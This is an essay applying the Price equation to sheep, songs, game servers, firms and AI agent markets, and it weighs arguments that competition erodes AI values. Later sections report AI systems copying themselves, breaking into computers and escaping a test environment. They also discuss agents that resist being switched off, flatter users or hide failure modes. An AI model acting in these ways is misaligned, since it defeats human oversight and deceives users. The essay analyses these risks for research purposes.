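Here are both methods applied to three versions of the market, always with 80 honest agents out of 100 at one developer and 20 out of 100 at the other. In the version already described, money decides growth. In another, honest agents grow by a factor of 1.3 and dishonest ones by 0.7, wherever they are. In the remaining version each developer has a budget for exactly 100 agents, and honest agents displace dishonest ones at the same developer. (The growth factors are then 1.1 and 0.6 at the mostly honest developer, and 1.4 and 0.9 at the other.)

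| What decides growth | Selection term | Multilevel Price: between / within developers | Contextual: group / individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's money | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0 | 0.15 / 0 |
| Agent's own honesty | 0.15 | 0.054 / 0.096 | 0 / 0.15 |
| Competition within a fixed budget | 0.08 | 0 / 0.08 | −0.045 / 0.125 |

When how well an agent does depends only on its own honesty, the multilevel Price equation still shows selection between developers, because one developer happens to have more of the agents that do well. Okasha and Otsuka make the same point with deer. A herd of fast deer outlives a herd of slow ones only because individual fast deer outlive individual slow deer.

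Contextual analysis gives the wrong answer when budgets are fixed, which biologists call soft selection. Both developers end up with as many agents as they started with, so neither gained on the other. But an agent does worse among honest colleagues than among dishonest ones, and the method counts this difference as a group effect.

Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, trace the disagreement to two different causal models. In contextual analysis, an individual's own trait has the same effect whatever group it is in. In the multilevel Price equation, the effect depends on how the individual compares with the rest of its group. Since each model is true of some populations, we can't determine which method is better from a general theorem or from data on traits and fitness alone.

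An experiment could show whether the multilevel Price equation or contextual analysis fits a given case. Aggressive male water striders, insects that live in patches on streams, get more matings, but females flee from patches with many aggressive males. Researchers could stop females from leaving. If a male's success still depends on how aggressive his neighbours are, males are competing within the patch, and the multilevel Price equation fits. If it depends only on his own aggressiveness, contextual analysis fits. Thies and Watson add that possibly neither fits, since real cases can lie in between, and they don't claim that such an experiment is feasible for any given species.

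In his 2006 book, Okasha favored contextual analysis on balance, but preferred the Price approach for soft selection. Bourrat (2016) argues that neither method provides an adequate causal decomposition for soft selection.

Users of either method should worry about the row for money. Both methods assign the whole 0.15 to the group level, which is reasonable because the developer does matter. But contextual analysis does this by putting a coefficient of 1.67 on the developer's *average honesty*. The poor developer could raise that average to 1 and gain no customers, so the coefficient is still confounded at the group level.

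### Luck

Fitness and a trait can vary together by chance, without a common cause. Suppose a coin toss for each of 200 agents, half of them honest, decides whether it leaves no copies or two, so honesty has no effect on the number of copies. The selection term will still rarely be exactly zero. It will typically be about 0.035 in either direction, nearly as large as the −0.04 in the market with three lineages.

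That calculation assumes 200 independent coin flips. In the market with a rich and a poor developer, all of a developer's agents succeed or fail together, so there are only two independent observations, and even a selection term of +0.15 is weak evidence about what would happen to other developers.

Chance doesn't always average out, either. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, points out that the original equation is exact only in hindsight, when every member's fitness is known. Looking ahead, each member has a range of possible fitnesses. Let f be the expected value of a member's fitness, v its variance and s its third central moment, which is positive when rare big successes stretch the distribution upwards. If luck is independent between members and offspring resemble their parents, the expected change is roughly

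Cov(z, f)/H − Cov(z, v)/(N f̄²) + Cov(z, s)/(N² f̄³)

where N is the size of the population, f̄ the average of f, and H the harmonic mean of the possible values of average fitness. (A harmonic mean gives extra weight to small values.)

Only the part containing Cov(z, f) is selection as Rice defines it, meaning that differences in the trait cause differences in *expected* offspring. Random variation makes even this part larger. In his example, one individual leaves 0 or 1 offspring and the other leaves 1 or 2, with equal chances. The second type's share rises by 7/24 on average, but it would rise by 6/24 in an infinite population with the same odds. The change in the average trait value is the covariance divided by average fitness, so the same covariance produces a larger change when there are few offspring.

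The term with v favours agents whose number of copies varies less. Suppose honest agents always leave one copy, while dishonest agents leave none or two with equal probability. Both kinds have the same expected fitness. With one agent of each kind, the honest share goes from ½ to either 1 or ⅓, an average gain of ⅙. With 200 agents, half of each kind, the average gain is only about 0.001 if the dishonest agents' outcomes are independent. But if the dishonest agents all run on the same model, so that either all of them leave two copies or all leave none, the average gain is again ⅙, however many agents there are.

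By Rice's definition that gain isn't selection, though it is part of what biologists call the selection differential. The definition seems a little narrow here, since honesty does cause the gain by removing the risk. Either way, we couldn't detect it from a single transition, just as in van Veelen's example of two parents.

### What a causal model has to account for

The Price equation organizes causal reasoning only in a limited sense. It specifies the quantities that a causal model has to account for, but it can't supply the causes. A model can match the overall change and still get those quantities wrong.

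In the market with two developers, for example, the records rule out retraining as the explanation, because the rise would then have appeared in the transmission term. Either money or honesty could still be driving growth. Both explanations give a selection term of +0.15 and a transmission term of zero, so the Price equation can't distinguish them. Comparing honest and dishonest agents from the same developer would help, because they should leave equally many copies if money is responsible. A better test would be an experiment that picks 40 of the poor developer's 80 dishonest agents at random, trains them to be honest, and checks whether they leave more copies than the other 40.

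## What has the decomposition shown when applied to real populations and markets?

The decomposition is useful if seeing its terms leads to a different conclusion than seeing only the total change. There are fewer cases to check than the equation's fame suggests. Bourrat, Godsoe and colleagues (2023), in *What is the price of using the Price equation in ecology?*, note that evolutionary biologists regularly use the equation to make theoretical claims but rarely apply it to data. Still, some have applied it to sheep and to computer-generated music, and economists have used nearly the same formula on firms for decades.

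### Where the sheep's weight went

The breeder's equation predicted that the Soay sheep of St Kilda would get heavier, but they got lighter. *The Dynamics of Phenotypic Change and the Shrinking Sheep of St. Kilda* (Ozgul and colleagues, 2009) decomposes the observed change instead of forecasting it, using the August weights of females over about 20 years.

The ordinary Price equation is awkward for animals that live for several years. A ewe who is alive in two successive Augusts counts as her own descendant, and so does her lamb, but she has put on weight and the lamb is small. Ozgul and colleagues therefore used an age-structured version, which separates survival from reproduction and treats lambs, yearlings, adults and old sheep as separate classes. The average contributions were:

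| Source of change | Grams per year |
|---|---|
| Growth of surviving sheep | +1,056 |
| Changes in the age mix through births | +659 |
| Changes in the age mix through deaths | +251 |
| Selection through survival | +153 |
| Selection through number of lambs | +32 |
| Difference between lambs and their mothers | −2,220 |
| Link between litter size and that difference | −12 |
| Total | −81 |

The largest numbers mostly reflect the life cycle. An August lamb weighs a little over half as much as an adult ewe, so each year's lambs lower the average weight and then raise it as they grow.

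Selection contributed +185 g a year, so it favoured large sheep even though the total change was −81 g. The total alone could have misled someone about the direction of selection, but biologists who worked on St Kilda already knew it. They wanted to know why selection had so little effect.

Ozgul and colleagues answered this by comparing mothers and daughters at the same age. Ewes younger than about four are still growing, and their daughters are on average lighter at birth than they were. By their first August, daughters weigh about 150 g less than their mothers did at that age. This leaves at most 185 − 150 = 35 g a year as a response to selection, or roughly 100 g per generation.

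A small positive response can't explain a decline, so they also looked at how each term had changed over the years. Growth between a sheep's first and second August had slowed by an average of 93 g a year, and faster growth in the following year made up only part of the loss. Separate regressions linked slow growth to crowding and winter weather. Milder winters kept small, slow-growing lambs alive, which lowered the average growth rate and made the island more crowded.

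This is probably the best example for defenders of the equation. The decomposition showed that the change was concentrated in the first year of life, which the researchers could not see from the raw trend, so they knew where to look for a cause. But they needed the regressions and a knowledge of sheep to trace the slower growth to milder winters.

The terms also don't match the causes one to one. Ozgul and colleagues conclude that selection explains little of the trend, which is correct for the two rows labelled selection. But they also say that growth slowed partly because slow growers had begun to survive the winter. That is a weakening of selection, and much of its effect appears in the row for growth.

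Because the split used only body weights, it also couldn't show whether the sheep's genes were changing. Childs, Sheldon and Rees (2016), in *The evolution of labile traits in sex- and age-structured populations*, point out that the age-structured equation works just as well on breeding values, but that nobody had yet used it to study genetic change in a demographic model. *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* estimated a small genetic increase in weight from DNA markers, about 11 g a year between 1990 and 2015. This is below the ceiling of 35 g, although the two studies didn't measure weight at the same ages. Simulated random drift produced at least as large a rise in about 6% of comparisons, so chance isn't quite excluded. The decline in adult weight seems to have stopped after 2005, which nobody could have predicted from the averages for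 earlier years.

Yellow-bellied marmots show a similar pattern. They have become larger, and *Climate warming and Bergmann's rule through time* attributes 52% of the change in size to growth rates and 3% to selection.

Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, used a different split to study the superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird. About 40% of young fairy-wrens die in the four weeks after they leave the nest, and heavier nestlings are more likely to live. The study calculated the slope of survival on measured mass and on the genetic part of mass. The slope for measured mass was clearly positive, at 0.108. The genetic slope was −0.025, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.107. By the same reasoning as with the sheep, something else probably caused both the higher weight and the better survival.

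### Three ways for songs to get simpler

In genetics, a steady change in one direction usually means selection, because DNA is copied faithfully and mutations don't favour any particular result. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle argues that this inference fails for culture, because people forget details, tidy up what they hear and adapt it to their own purposes, and their changes tend to go in the same direction.

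Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, illustrates this with songs. Each singer's style has an entropy, which is high if the next note is hard to predict and low if the song is repetitive and easy to learn. A singer's fitness is the number of people who learn from them. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner taking five singers as models, under three sets of assumptions:

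| Who attracts learners | What learners do to the songs | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singers of simple songs | Copy them without bias | Negative | About zero |
| Anyone, at random | Simplify them slightly | About zero | Negative |
| Virtuosos with complex songs | Simplify them more | Positive | Negative, and larger |

Average entropy fell in almost exactly the same way in all three simulations, even though there was no selection with random learning and selection favoured complex songs with virtuosos. A researcher who had only the averages might attribute the decline to selection for simple songs each time.

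Nettle uses this example to answer the charge that the equation is trivial. He grants that it is a tautology, but says that people can't see whether selection produced the total until they rewrite it as two terms.

This is a good answer to the claim that the split is useless, but it doesn't address the claim that the split adds no information, which Nettle concedes. The example is also easier than any real case, because Nettle wrote the rules that the singers followed. A researcher studying actual singers would need to know who had learned from whom and how strong each influence was, which few records of folk music are likely to show.

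Computer-generated music avoids the problem because the computer keeps the records. In the DarwinTunes experiment, Robert MacCallum and three colleagues stored a population of digital "genomes", each encoding a short loop of sound. People rated the loops online. The program discarded the worst ones and bred new loops by recombining and mutating the genomes of the rest. The loops became more appealing for 500 to 600 generations and then stopped improving.

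In *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory* (2022), Baravalle and Luque present this as an exemplary use of the Price equation. When the average stops changing, the two terms must both be zero or cancel out. Recombination and mutation hadn't stopped, so cancelling was more likely. The main possibilities were then that listeners' choices mattered less than before or that copying did more damage. Further analysis suggested that selection was as strong as before, so MacCallum's team looked for a problem in copying. They argued that the best loops had come to depend on particular combinations of chords and rhythms, which recombination kept breaking up.

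Baravalle and Luque call the equation a heuristic guide, which seems about right, though its guidance here was modest. People can infer without the equation that if selection continues and nothing changes, something must be counteracting it, but the equation made that inference precise enough to check.

### Rules on game servers

Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, applied the decomposition to a much larger set of real communities, 14,859 privately run servers for the game Minecraft. The people who run these servers set rules by installing small programs that, for example, let administrators control players or protect private property. The researchers recorded each server's rules and number of players between 2014 and 2016. A community's trait value was the share of its rules of a given kind, and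 its fitness was the growth in its share of all players.

Communities with more administrative rules gained players, so the selection term for these rules was positive. The rest of the change was negative. The overall trend in administrative rules would have hidden both effects.

The meaning of the effects is less clear. Zhong and colleagues call everything outside the selection term "stochastic", but this remainder would also include an administrator's deliberate decision to remove a rule. They also assume that such changes are unrelated to growth, which the Price equation doesn't require. They state that the covariance has no direction, so rules may help a community grow, or a growing community may need more rules. Before the analysis, they dropped about 70,000 servers that hadn't lasted a month. Closing within weeks is about the clearest way for a community to be selected against, so the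 selection term leaves out some of the strongest selection.

### Grass and clover

Ecologists have borrowed the split for a question that isn't about evolution, namely why a plot sown with several species may yield more than its species do on their own. Their best-known formula, which Loreau and Hector published in 2001, is

O − M̄ = n Cov(M, Δp) + n M̄ Δp̄

O is the yield of the mixed plot, n is the number of species, and M is a species' yield when grown alone. For each species, Δp is its yield in the mixture as a fraction of M, minus the fraction of the plot sown with it. Loreau and Hector call the covariance part the selection effect and the other part the complementarity effect.

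Suppose grass alone yields 10 and clover alone yields 4. Sown half and half, they should yield 7, but the grass yields 8 and the clover 1.6, for a total of 9.6. Grass has reached 0.8 of its full yield and clover 0.4, where we expected 0.5 for each, so Δp is +0.3 for grass and −0.1 for clover. The surplus of 2.6 divides into a selection effect of 1.2, because the more productive species did better than its share, and a complementarity effect of 1.4, because the two did better than their shares on average. Without this division, an ecologist might credit the whole surplus to the species helping each other or using different resources.

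The labels depend on the assumption that half the seed gives half the yield. Suppose that plants crowd others of their own species, so that each species sown at half density still reaches 80% of its full yield, and that grass and clover don't affect each other. The mixture then yields 8 + 3.2 = 11.2, and the formula gives a complementarity effect of 4.2. Pradeep Pillai and Tarik Gouhier, two contributors to the dialogue that Bourrat and colleagues published, argue that the method gives inflated and incorrect estimates when yield isn't proportional to density. A defender could reply that leaving each other room is what complementarity means, and the arithmetic is correct on either view.

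Pillai and Gouhier think nearly all the ecological versions of the equation are bookkeeping with scientific-sounding labels. Van Veelen says a decomposition can be tautological and general, or tautological and meaningful, but not all three. William Godsoe replies that the definition of population growth, this year's number minus last year's, is just as tautological, and nobody calls it meaningless. Werner Ulrich and Nicholas Gotelli compare the decomposition to the analysis of variance, where everyone knows the parts add up and the interest is in how big each one is.

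Godsoe's comparison is a little too simple, because there are many ways to divide up a yield but only one way to subtract last year's number from this year's. Ulrich and Gotelli have a better point, but it needs examples, and none of the contributors works through a data set in which the split changed a conclusion. The dialogue's epilogue recommends that ecologists compare the size of each part with a null model's prediction. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a complementarity effect of 1.4 is surprising.

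### Productivity within and between firms

Economists who study productivity face the same problem as Nettle's observer. An industry's output per worker can rise because firms improve or because efficient firms take market share from inefficient ones. To separate the two, economists write average productivity as Σsᵢπᵢ, where sᵢ is a firm's share of the industry and πᵢ is its productivity. This is the same as the average trait value in the Price equation. When average productivity changes, the "between" part, due to shifts in market share, corresponds to the selection term, and the "within" part, due to changes inside firms, corresponds to the transmission term.

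As with the pay gap between two groups of workers, the answer depends on which values the economist holds fixed. Suppose two firms each have half of an industry. Firm A's productivity stays at 10, and its share grows to 60%. Firm B's share shrinks to 40%, but its productivity rises from 8 to 12. The industry's average productivity rises by 1.8, from 9 to 10.8.

| How the economist values the changes | Between firms | Within firms |
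|---|---|---|
| Shifts in share at starting productivity, improvements at final shares (Price equation) | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| Shifts in share at final productivity, improvements at starting shares | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| Both at the average of the two dates | 0 | +1.8 |

Depending on the method, the market selected for productivity, against it, or not at all, because Firm A was the more productive firm at the start of the period but the less productive one by the end. Some economists report the overlap (here −0.4) as a separate item, which at least makes the ambiguity visible. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan discussed in 2001 how sensitive such results are to the method.

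Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) cite that discussion in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* as a reason for applying a single formula to several countries. They used the formula based on averages, measuring market share by each firm's share of employment and productivity by value added per employee. Their data covered 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, mostly from 2000 to 2007.

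| Country | Firms | Between-firm part of productivity growth (median industry) | Variation in sales growth that productivity explains (median industry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| UK | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| US | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

Changes within firms therefore made up 90% or more of productivity growth in the typical industry. The difference between 10% and −1% is too small to take seriously, given how much the result depends on the formula. The finding that changes within firms dominate is more secure, because most earlier studies found the same using various formulas. Some, including studies of the UK and Canada, even found a negative between-firm part.

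Selection was weak even though firms differed widely in productivity. In the UK, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. In the regression form of the Price equation, the slope was small despite the large variance.

Dosi and colleagues regard the between part as only an indirect measure of selection, so they also tested how well a firm's productivity explains its sales growth (last column of the table). Almost all of the explanatory power came from *changes* in productivity. Firms that were becoming more efficient tended to grow, while those that were already efficient but not improving grew hardly any faster than the rest.

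The Price equation counts a link between growth and improvement, Cov(w, Δz), as part of the transmission term. If customers rewarded only improvement, the selection term could therefore be close to zero even though competition was deciding which firms grew. The link could also run from growth to productivity, since a firm that wins a large order and fills it with the same staff becomes more productive by definition. Dosi and colleagues found that past growth didn't predict later productivity, but this doesn't rule out a link within the same year. They expect any bias to exaggerate the effect of productivity, in which case selection would be even weaker than they estimated.

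Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, studied French and Italian firms and found that differences in efficiency mainly led to lasting differences in profit. Neither productivity nor profit had much to do with growth. An efficient firm could apparently stay highly profitable for years without growing much, unlike in simple models where the fitter type always takes over.

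### Entry and exit

Market selection might work mostly by driving bad firms out of business. The Price equation can accommodate this, since a firm that closes has a fitness of zero. New firms are harder to include because, like immigrants, they have no parents in the earlier population. Economists usually give them a separate term.

Dosi and colleagues couldn't measure either effect in 2015 because their data didn't distinguish firms that had closed from firms that had failed to report, and their formula used only firms with figures for two consecutive years. Like the Minecraft study, theirs therefore leaves out some of the cases that selection was most likely to eliminate. The earlier research they summarize found that about half of new firms close within five years. In that research, studies of the US and Israel found that this turnover adds a little to productivity, and a study of Canada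 found that it adds more.

*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) fills part of this gap by following newly founded American firms. More productive newcomers were more likely to survive, but more profitable ones weren't. These differences explained only a modest part of the variation in exit rates. Selection was stronger in services, in low-tech industries and in industries where a few big firms didn't dominate.

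### How much to read into weak selection

Together, these results are fairly good evidence that markets select only weakly for productivity among established manufacturers, but poor evidence about any particular industry. Reallocation between firms made up 57% of productivity growth in French textiles, but its contribution was negative in the other three countries. In computers and electronics it made up 51% in the UK, around 30% in France and the US, and −3% in Germany. If these shares measured a lasting property of an industry, its rank in one country should help predict its rank in another, but for most pairs of countries it didn't. A decomposition of the French figures therefore describes what happened in France and isn't a reliable guide to the same industries elsewhere.

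The results also concern only productivity, the trait that economists measure most often. Markets could select weakly for productivity and strongly for something else, such as a good sales force or a willingness to cut corners, because each trait has its own covariance with growth.

Competition can still be important or harmful when the between part is small. A firm that copies a rival's cheaper process for fear of losing customers raises the within part, and if it copies quickly enough, market shares may hardly move. The same could happen with AI agents. If a developer sees a less honest rival gaining customers and retrains its own agents to match before it loses any more, nearly all of the fall in honesty would appear in the within part. A regulator who watched only market shares would then conclude that competition had nothing to do with the fall.

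## Does the case that market selection will erode AI values follow from the equation?

**Value erosion** is a fall, over time, in how far the AI agents in use hold the values people want them to hold. The best-known argument that competition will cause it comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, appeals to the Price equation by name. (The paper also uses the phrase "value erosion", but for something else: the weakening of human values, such as autonomy, by AI that does too much for us.)

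### From three conditions to selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build unselfish agents, but others won't, and the selfish agents will outcompete the rest.

"Selfish" has a technical meaning here. An agent behaves selfishly if it helps its own information (its code, design or habits) spread, often in ways that harm others. It doesn't have to intend anything. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job will often count as selfish.

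To show that natural selection will apply to AI at all, Hendrycks uses three conditions that Lewontin set out in 1970:

- **Variation**: individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention**: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness**: different variants spread at different rates.

AI agents seem to meet all three conditions. Companies will adapt them to different tasks under different rules, and a less scrupulous company might replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Developers copy and modify earlier models, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse architectures and data. Customers adopt some agents more than others.

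This is all hard to dispute, but the three conditions would hold just as well in a market where buyers reward honesty. Hendrycks writes that natural selection is "assured given basic conditions", which leaves only its intensity in question, but its direction is in question too.

Hendrycks argues separately for the direction of selection, on the grounds that agents with weaker constraints have more options. An agent willing to break the law usually does as well as a law-abiding one, and does better when it can gain by breaking the law unnoticed. Agents may also spread by seeming more useful than they are, by making themselves awkward to switch off, or by gaining resources.

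Hendrycks also considers why animals cooperate and doubts that the same mechanisms would protect us. Returning favours makes sense for an AI only while humans have something to offer it. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another, since they are more like each other than like us. (The paper states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round here, with the ratio of cost to benefit exceeding relatedness, but the intended point is clear.)

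The argument from options holds only if customers and regulators don't respond to an agent's having more options. Suppose breaking a rule earns 10 when nobody notices and costs 100 when somebody does. Breaking it is then profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is below about 9%. A bank might also pay extra for an agent it knows won't lie to it. Hendrycks lists real usefulness among the traits that help an agent spread, so selection could favour a mixture of traits people want and traits they don't.

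Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded safety. As evidence, he compares IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which in 1997 followed explicit rules that people could inspect, with today's neural networks, which even their developers don't fully understand. The comparison shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it is only indirect evidence about selfishness, because opaque systems aren't necessarily selfish.

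### What the Price equation does in the argument

Hendrycks mentions the Price equation three times in his main argument but never calculates anything with it. He cites it as a sign that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology, as the formal justification for Lewontin's conditions, and as proof that retention requires only similarity between versions, not exact copying.

The equation doesn't even require successors to resemble their predecessors, as Frank's example of pupils and lamp posts showed. But it can explain why Lewontin's conditions matter. The selection term is zero without differences in both honesty and growth. If successors don't resemble their predecessors at all and the range of scores stays the same, the transmission term cancels any change due to selection. So the conditions are necessary for selection to have a lasting effect on honesty, but they don't guarantee one,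 because growth may be unrelated to honesty.

An appendix to the paper gives a stricter version, which Hendrycks takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait evolves by natural selection if it varies, if it covaries with how much information individuals leave behind, *partly because the trait affects that amount*, and if the variation persists without bias. The argument needs this version because it excludes the market where honest agents spread because their developer was rich, as well as retraining that pushes all agents in one direction. But it is also much harder to satisfy. Hendrycks suggests in the appendix that accurate, cheap or self-preserving AI agents will spread. Of these traits, only self-preservation has much to do with selfishness.

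### Two later versions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they can't function without people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI replaces most labour, workers lose both their bargaining power and the income that lets them influence what companies produce. The argument doesn't require selfish AI or a sudden jump in ability.

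This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. Companies that insist on strict human oversight will be slower than those that hand decisions to AI, so they will either give up the oversight or lose business to companies that have given it up. In the Price equation, the population is the companies and the trait is the amount of human oversight. Companies that lose business contribute to the selection term, and companies that give up oversight contribute to the transmission term.

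Kulveit and colleagues add that the buyers may change, a possibility that Lewontin's conditions leave out. Today, an AI agent's success depends mostly on what people and their employers will pay for. If AI systems come to make most purchasing decisions, a trait that people value could stop helping an agent to spread, even if the agents themselves had not changed.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) presents a more biological version of the case. Szathmáry helped create the theory of major evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to bodies. The paper reviews techniques that already use variation and selection, including evolutionary searches for better prompts and models. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.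 It recommends restricting replication and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

### Four premises

Let z be how far an agent holds some desired value, such as honesty. By the Price equation, the average falls over a period exactly when

Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz) < 0

To get from there to a forecast that market selection will erode the value, we need four factual premises:

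1. The agents in use differ in how far they hold the value.
2. Those that hold it less spread faster, so the covariance is negative.
3. The covariance stays negative for many periods.
4. Changes between agents and their successors, including retraining by developers, don't make up for the loss.

None of these follows from the identity. The three lineages of AI agents, with honesty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, show how much can change while the equation still balances:

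| Change to the original market | Selection term | Transmission term | Average honesty after one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0 | 0.56 |
| All three lineages start at 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The most and least honest lineages swap growth factors | +0.04 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Developers add 0.04 to every agent's score | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Developers of A and B cut honesty by 0.10 to imitate C | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.50 |

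Competition can erode honesty even without a negative covariance, because developers can imitate a rival, as in the last row, but selection can erode it only if the covariance is negative.

The strength of selection matters as much as its direction. Suppose honest and dishonest agents start in equal numbers, and the dishonest ones grow 3% faster each quarter. The honest share then takes more than 18 years to fall to 10%. If the dishonest agents grow 30% faster, it takes about two years. These forecasts would call for very different policies. Data on firms show that markets select only weakly for productivity, which is a reason not to assume the larger growth difference.

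### Is there enough inherited variation?

Sixteen years before Hendrycks, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the Price equation to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he answered Perry Metzger's claim that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure by asking how *much* pressure they produce.

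Corporations compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies. But a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, whereas DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters. If the resemblance between companies disappears within four generations, selection that happened more than four generations ago leaves no trace. Bankruptcy still removes bad companies, just as short-lived stars burn out, but the surviving stars don't pass on their longevity to new ones.

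Tiny self-copying machines would have the opposite problem, because they might copy themselves so perfectly that they would hardly vary. Engineers could encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole design. If an inherited defect still let one machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, the defect might correlate perfectly with faster copying, but the speeds would differ by only one part in a hundred million. The change in the average depends on the covariance, which would be negligible.

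Yudkowsky concludes that evolution builds complex adaptations only if there is substantial variation in both traits and reproduction, a lasting correlation between them, faithful inheritance over many generations and frequent replacement of the population. AI agents meet some of these conditions better than corporations do, because software copies exactly and developers replace old models quickly. It is less clear that AI agents will go through enough generations. Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime, but that requires AIs to design and launch their successors with little human involvement. If new models arrive every few months, ten years of competition gives only a few dozen generations.

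The best reply, from a reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay, is that selection can do harm without building anything complex. The comment's example is a group of self-copying machines with a circuit that prevents endless copying. If the circuit fails in one machine and its copies inherit the defect, they could overrun everything after a single step of selection.

This reply seems right, and it applies to AI because removing a safeguard is much easier than evolving an eye. But selection among exact copies can't push the average below the worst agent's score. If every agent in a market scores at least 0.8 for honesty, the average will stay at 0.8 or above until somebody introduces one that scores lower than 0.8. The danger from a few rounds of selection therefore depends heavily on which agents developers release.

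### Who decides which agents get copied?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think Hendrycks chose the wrong biological comparison. In *The Selfish Machine*, they compare AI development to domestication. Breeders look ahead and choose the traits they want, which could include obedience and a lack of aggression. The more intelligent planning directs the process, the less it resembles the blind natural selection that produced selfish animals. They argue that even a ruthless market needn't favour selfish AI.

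Their test for domestication is control over reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains it with pets. People decide which dogs breed, and they rarely breed a dog that attacks a human. House cats are only partly domesticated, since many choose their own mates. In Price terms, people determine w and can make its covariance with a desired value positive.

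Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the breeder scenarios of Müller and colleagues with domestication and their ecosystem scenarios with going feral. The two camps therefore disagree less about the danger of feral AI than about how close we are to it and how safe it is to breed AI.

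Hendrycks had already answered the objection about breeding. A developer under competitive pressure selects whatever sells, so its choice reflects market demand. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection here. This is the strongest reply to the domestication argument. Breeders made some pit bulls aggressive towards other animals, for example, because buyers wanted that. Control over reproduction makes AI agents serve the people in control, who may not want what everyone else wants.

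But the reply doesn't show that the market's demands are bad. If customers want agents that don't deceive them, a developer who selects whatever sells will select against deception of customers. This selection may not work against deception of third parties, because a company might buy an agent that misleads the company's competitors or a tax inspector.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can also go wrong by accident. As AI systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests often miss rare disasters. If an agent fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If whatever causes the failure also makes the agent slightly better at ordinary tasks, the developer will unknowingly select for it.

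Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked like this, and that they bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is fair, but a dog that nobody recognized as dangerous could bite only a few people before its owner found out, while a model with the same hidden fault might be running in a million places.

Boudry also denies that AI deception is the kind that evolution produces. A moth whose wings mimic something else spreads its genes by fooling predators, whereas a deployed language model gains nothing from fooling its users, since its future copies don't depend on doing so. Whether this is true depends on how developers decide which models to develop further. If they use customer ratings, and flattery raises the ratings, flattering models leave more descendants. The Price equation requires a count of those descendants, whether or not the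 model has any interest in the result.

The boundary between bred and feral AI may also be less secure than Boudry suggests. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. A reader of Boudry's essay adds that a system running OpenAI models escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. These cases show that control can fail, but an escaped agent becomes feral in the evolutionary sense only if its copies keep reproducing, differ from one another and pass on their differences. Müller and colleagues agree that the copying seen so far isn't a result of evolution. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

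### Could good agents compete in the same way?

Another objection is that good values are not a handicap, even though competition may be fierce and nobody may be in control. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually need money, computing power and protection first. An agent that wants to help people can therefore copy the strategy of one that wants to make paperclips, and behave differently only when it comes to use the resources it has gained. Both then grow at the same rate, so the covariance between growth and ultimate goals is zero.

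The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the "strategy-stealing assumption". An example about space best shows its appeal. Suppose one civilization wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives, and its rival wants only to expand. The first can also expand at full speed, and start on the happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Until then, all it has to carry in addition is the instructions for what to do at the end. If carrying them slows its probes by one part in a trillion, it will be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the expansion ends before the gap grows large enough to matter.

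The example depends on the handicap being tiny. If good values reduce an agent's growth by 1% in every round, and good and bad agents start in equal numbers, the good ones make up only 27% of the population after 100 rounds.

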